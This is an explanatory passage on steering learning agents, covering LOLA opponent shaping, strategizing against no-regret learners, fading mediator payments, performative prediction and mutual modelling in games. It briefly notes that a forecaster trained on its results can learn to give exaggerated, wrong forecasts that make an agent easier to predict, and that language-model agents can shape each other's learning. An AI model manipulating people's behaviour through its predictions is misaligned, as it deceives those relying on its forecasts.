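A steerer with many purposes can acquire the information it needs by learning a separate model of the agent. Such a model is easier to inspect and correct, and the steerer can use it for a new purpose without further experiments on the agent. Dezfouli and colleagues reused a model in this way in the trust game, where they trained both the selfish and the fair adversary on the same model of 232 people.

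## Steering an agent that learns or reacts to being modelled

Steering an agent that keeps learning requires a model of how the agent responds now and a model of how each input changes its later responses.

A plan can fail if the steerer doesn't model how the other agent learns. Suppose a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma currently cooperates half the time, whatever its partner does. A steerer that models only these outputs will always defect, because its moves don't seem to affect the player's. But if the player gradually adopts whatever scores best, steady defection teaches it to defect, and the steerer ends up scoring 1 point a round. The steerer could have taught the player to cooperate, and scored 3 points a round, by answering cooperation with cooperation.

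### Learning with the partner's learning in mind

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that accounts for this effect. An ordinary, or *naive*, learner repeatedly adjusts its policy's parameters in the direction that most increases its own expected score, as if its partner would never change. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase the score it will get after its partner's next adjustment.

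Let θ₁ be the LOLA agent's parameters, θ₂ its partner's, and V₁ and V₂ their expected scores. The symbol ∇₁ stands for the rate of change with respect to θ₁, and ∇₂ for the same with respect to θ₂. The agent calculates its update as follows:

- It predicts its partner's next step. A naive learner with step size η will change its parameters by Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂.
- It estimates what that step is worth to itself, which is about ∇₂V₁ · Δθ₂.
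- It works out how a change in its own policy would alter the step. Since V₂ depends on θ₁, so does Δθ₂, and its rate of change is η∇₁∇₂V₂.
- It adds this indirect effect to the direct one and moves θ₁ in the direction ∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

A small example shows what the extra term does. In Foerster and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players score −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. A lone defector scores 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Cooperating therefore costs a player 1 point and gives its partner 2. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability y in every round. The LOLA agent cooperates with probability r after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. Always defecting means r = 0, and r = 1 is tit for tat, apart from the first move. The long-run scores per round are

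V₁ = −2 + 2y − ry and V₂ = −2 − y + 2ry.

The direct effect of raising r on V₁ is −y, so a naive learner would lower r until it always defected. But the partner's next step is η(2r − 1), which grows by 2η per unit of r, and the LOLA agent gains 2 − r for each unit increase in y. The LOLA agent therefore changes r in proportion to −y + 2η(2 − r). If y and r are both 0.5, this equals −0.5 + 3η, so the agent moves toward tit for tat if η is above 1/6 and toward defection if η is below it. LOLA accounts for only the partner's next step, so it undervalues teaching a slow learner.

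In the experiments, each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, close to the score for constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and 81% of their play was consistent with tit for tat, compared with 21% for the naive learners. When the agents had to estimate the rates of change from sampled games, LOLA agents averaged −1.17 a round, and 66% of their play was consistent with tit for tat.

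Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner:

| Pair | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

The naive learner did better with a LOLA partner than with another naive learner, although the LOLA agent gained more.

### Inferring the partner's policy from its moves

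These LOLA agents could read their partner's parameters, which someone who sees only inputs and outputs can't do. Another version of LOLA estimates the parameters by fitting a copy of the partner's policy to the partner's recent moves, with the same log loss as an ordinary imitator. It refits the copy repeatedly because the partner keeps changing.

Foerster and colleagues tested this version on the Coin Game instead of the prisoner's dilemma. A red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour when they could read each other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to estimate them.

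Even a perfect model of the partner's current policy can get its next learning update wrong, because a neural network can produce the same outputs with many different weight settings, and those settings affect what it learns next. The steerer also needs to know the partner's learning rule, and LOLA assumes one.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends this line of work, called *opponent shaping*, to language models, and says it is the first to do so. Its method, ShapeLLM, is model-free, meaning that the shaper learns from repeated interaction, with structured text prompts, without calculating its partner's next learning step. The paper reports that language-model agents can influence each other's learning through interaction alone. This matters most for agents still training on their interactions.

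### Learners without regret

A steerer may know much less about a learner than LOLA assumes. One common assumption is only that the learner does well in hindsight. Its *regret* after T rounds is the gap between what the best single action would have earned and what the learner did earn:

Regret = max over b of Σₜ u(aₜ, b) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ),

where aₜ is the steerer's move in round t, bₜ the learner's, and u the learner's payoff. A *no-regret* learner keeps its expected regret growing more slowly than T, whatever the steerer does, so the average per round goes to zero.

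Regret takes the steerer's moves as given and ignores how a different action would have changed them. With the usual payoffs, tit for tat earns 3 a round against a cooperative partner. Always defecting would have earned 5 against the same moves, so tit for tat has a regret of 2 a round. In fact each cooperation costs a player at least 1 point compared with defecting in that round. A no-regret learner therefore cooperates in a vanishing share of rounds, and no choice of moves can steer it to do otherwise. (LOLA's naive partner could learn to cooperate because it was adjusting a whole policy for the repeated game.)

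In other games, knowing that a learner has no regret is very useful to the steerer. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove that a steerer who knows the learner's payoffs can get as close as it likes to the *Stackelberg value* over a long run, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. This value is the most the steerer could earn per round by committing to fixed probabilities for its moves and letting the learner choose its best reply. The steerer plays the best fixed probabilities, shifted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best. Any other reply then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can choose other replies only rarely.

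The steerer can do better still against a *mean-based* learner, which nearly always plays the action with the best record so far. Many standard learning algorithms work this way. Here is a game adapted from Deng and colleagues, with the steerer's payoff first in each cell:

| Steerer's move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

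The Stackelberg value is 0. But suppose the steerer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The "record" columns show what each of the learner's actions would have earned in total by the end of each stage:

| Rounds | Left's record | Middle's record | Right's record | Learner plays | Steerer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 501–550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left | 0 |
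| 551–1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right | 900 |

The steerer averages 0.9 a round. The learner earns 0 in total, and no single action would have earned it more, so it has no regret. But it would have earned 450 more points by playing Middle instead of Right every time. A learner with *no swap regret* also has no such gain to make from replacing one action with another, and Deng and colleagues prove that a steerer can't beat the Stackelberg value against such a learner. The steerer can't beat it against a learner with only two actions either.

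The steerer only has to track these running totals to plan against a mean-based learner. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best plan. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) later argued that this kind of planning can be computationally hard.

### Payments that fade away

A steerer with enough money can pay learners to behave in almost any way. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, ask when the average payment can shrink to zero. Their steerer, a *mediator*, watches several no-regret learners play each other.

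In the stag hunt game, two hunters get 4 points each if they both hunt the stag. A hunter who hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. If both hunters are learning and start out mostly hunting hares, hunting the stag scores less on average, so they never switch to it.

Now the mediator promises 4 points to anyone who hunts the stag alone. Hunting the stag then always earns 4 points and hunting a hare always earns 3, so each hare hunt adds 1 point to a learner's regret. If each learner's regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000 points, each hunts hares at most 1,000 times. The mediator pays only when one learner hunts the stag and the other hunts a hare. This happens in at most 2,000 rounds, so the mediator pays at most 8,000 points in total, or less than 0.01 points per round.

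This works because hunting the stag together is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither hunter would gain by switching alone. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so the mediator would have to give each player at least 2 points in every round, forever, to sustain it.

In some equilibria a player has another action that is just as good, so the mediator must also pay a small standing bonus α for the right one. A learner whose regret over T rounds is about √T can still choose the wrong action about √T/α times, or in a share 1/(α√T) of the rounds. A larger bonus costs more but reduces this share. The bonus and the share are equal when α = T^(−1/4), which is the general rate Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove. For a million rounds, both are about 0.03.

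They also prove that no fixed total budget is enough for a long enough run. In the stag hunt, one learner could hunt the stag alone until the money ran out, after which both could hunt hares forever with almost no regret. Steering is also harder in games with several moves per round, where the mediator may see only the moves the players make and not what they would have done in other situations. With such limited observation, steering is impossible in general if payments per round have a fixed cap. If the cap can grow with T, steering is possible, but the guaranteed rate falls to T^(−1/8), or about 0.18 for a million rounds.

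### When the learner's payoffs are unknown

Deng and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the steerer knows the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that the guarantee fails without this knowledge. The paper constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the steerer uses, it falls short of the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round against some no-regret learner in one of the games. The steerer could reach that value in either game if it knew which one it was playing, but a learner can have no regret without revealing its payoffs through its play.

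Knowing more about the learning rule can solve the problem. Suppose the learner has two actions and always shifts toward the better reply to the steerer's last move, so the direction of the shift shows which reply is better. If the steerer also has two actions, it can search for the mixture at which the learner changes direction, halving the range each time. After ten rounds, it has located this switching point to within a thousandth. It then commits to a mixture close to that point, on the side where the learner prefers the reply the steerer wants.

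Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar give a similar method for learners that have more actions and follow a known update formula with known step sizes. The steerer can then infer the learner's payoffs from the size of each update, even with some noise. As in inverse reinforcement learning, it can't distinguish between payoffs that lead to the same best replies, but it doesn't need to.

Both methods assume the steerer sees the learner's probabilities in every round. If the steerer has only a log of moves, those probabilities may change before the steerer can estimate them.

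A learner with a stronger regret guarantee can be easier to steer. According to Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, earlier work by Brown and colleagues suggests that a steerer can learn to steer any learner with *no adaptive regret*, meaning low regret over every stretch of rounds. Such a learner has to respond promptly when its best action changes, which reveals its payoffs.

A mediator can also use payments to learn about the players. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), the mediator spends some rounds testing how no-regret players respond under a chosen payment rule and other rounds steering them. If steering interrupts a test, the mediator later resumes the test where it stopped.

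### An agent that hears the forecast

Some agents change their behaviour in response to the model's predictions. Drivers who hear that a road will be congested may avoid it, which makes the forecast wrong. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern believed that economic forecasts were invalid because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. Researchers now call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts.

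Let f(p) be the probability that an agent acts after hearing a forecast that it will act with probability p. The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p. If f(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p, the only accurate forecast is 0.2/0.3, or 2/3. A forecaster can find it by repeatedly announcing how often the agent acted after the previous forecast. Starting from 0, the forecaster announces 0.20, 0.34, 0.44 and 0.51, each 30% closer to 2/3 than the one before. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the same cycle in machine learning, where releasing a model changes the data that its developers use to train the next one.

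Three scholars answered Morgenstern in the 1950s by proving that a self-confirming forecast exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. For one agent, suppose f(p) is the probability that it acts after hearing the forecast p. Since f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, a continuous f must equal p for some p from 0 to 1. Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if the agent acts exactly when the forecast is one half or less, every forecast is wrong.

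There may also be several correct forecasts. If an agent acts exactly when the forecast p is above one half, forecasts of 0 and 1 both confirm themselves. The forecaster can steer the agent by choosing between them and be right either way. For example, if depositors withdraw their money exactly when they expect a bank run, a forecast of a run and a forecast of no run would both be accurate, but the first would ruin the bank. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can always efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and still meet strict standards of accuracy. It adds that these predictions aren't always desirable.

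A forecaster may also want its forecast to be wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes forecasting to be accurate from forecasting to influence the outcome, and gives the example of predicting an illness early enough to prevent it.

Log loss does not always reward honest forecasts in this setting. Suppose the agent acts with probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p after hearing forecast p. The self-confirming forecast of 2/3 has an expected log loss of 0.64. A forecast of 0.96 makes the agent act 87% of the time and has an expected log loss of 0.45. This forecast is wrong, but it makes the agent much easier to predict. A forecaster that trains on its results while the agent hears its forecasts can therefore learn to exaggerate, even if its designer wanted only accuracy.

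A forecaster also can't learn f from a log in which it always announced the same number. If it always announced 0.5, this agent would act 55% of the time, and the forecaster couldn't tell it from an agent that acts 55% of the time whatever the forecast. The forecaster can separate the two by varying what it announces, as it would vary any other input. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) likewise treats releasing a prediction as an intervention on the outcome.

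### Two agents that model each other

Keeping a forecast secret prevents these effects only if the forecaster doesn't act on it where the agent can see. If the forecaster and the agent forecast each other and act on their forecasts, each also has to model the other's model.

When two LOLA agents interact, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this assumption inconsistent and describes LOLA agents as "arrogant", because they expect to shape their partner without having to adapt to its attempts to shape them. The mistake did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents still cooperated. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order agent, which correctly assumes that its partner uses LOLA. Against a LOLA agent it scored −1.17, worse than the −1.04 that an ordinary LOLA agent scored.

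Mutual modelling is harder when the players' interests conflict. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) studies matching pennies, a game where two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ. The prize depends on the outcome, for example an ice cream for matching heads and a milkshake for matching tails, and neither player knows exactly how much the other values each prize.

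Suppose A is fairly sure that B will show tails. A then shows tails for certain. If B is also a good forecaster, B expects this and shows heads, so A's forecast was wrong. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them randomises. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. For example, if B expects A to show heads with probability 0.127, B randomises only if its values for four different prizes satisfy one exact equation. If those values are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy it is zero.

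This argument covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead, whatever their beliefs and learning rules, as long as they learn only from each other's moves. If the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and their play doesn't come close to an equilibrium.

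An earlier theorem by Kalai and Lehrer seems to imply the opposite. Rational players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will learn to predict each other if each gives some weight, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. That requirement is the realizability condition again, and Nachbar argued that it is very hard to meet in games like this one. For example, if each player assumes that the other is tossing a biased coin, the best reply is almost always to show heads for certain or tails for certain, so neither player behaves in a way that the other considers possible.

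The theorem depends heavily on perfect rationality, which requires a player who values heads a trillionth of a point more than tails to show heads every time. A noisily rational player with the same preference would choose almost at random, and its probabilities would change continuously with its forecast. Two such players have at least one pair of forecasts that are both correct, for the same reason that a continuous f has a self-confirming forecast, but they may not find that pair.

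LOLA agents also avoid the problem. In Foerster and colleagues' matching pennies experiments, pairs of LOLA agents learned to show heads half the time, the game's equilibrium, in 99% of cases, while pairs of naive learners never did. But the LOLA agents knew each other's payoffs and parameters, and they adjusted their probabilities in small steps instead of switching to the best reply.

The result also does little to rule out learning by an observer who isn't playing. Foster and Young note that the players' average behaviour can look regular from outside. If both use fictitious play, for example, the frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium, even though the players keep mispredicting each other's next move. An observer could learn those frequencies from a log, but might lose that advantage by joining the game and acting on them.
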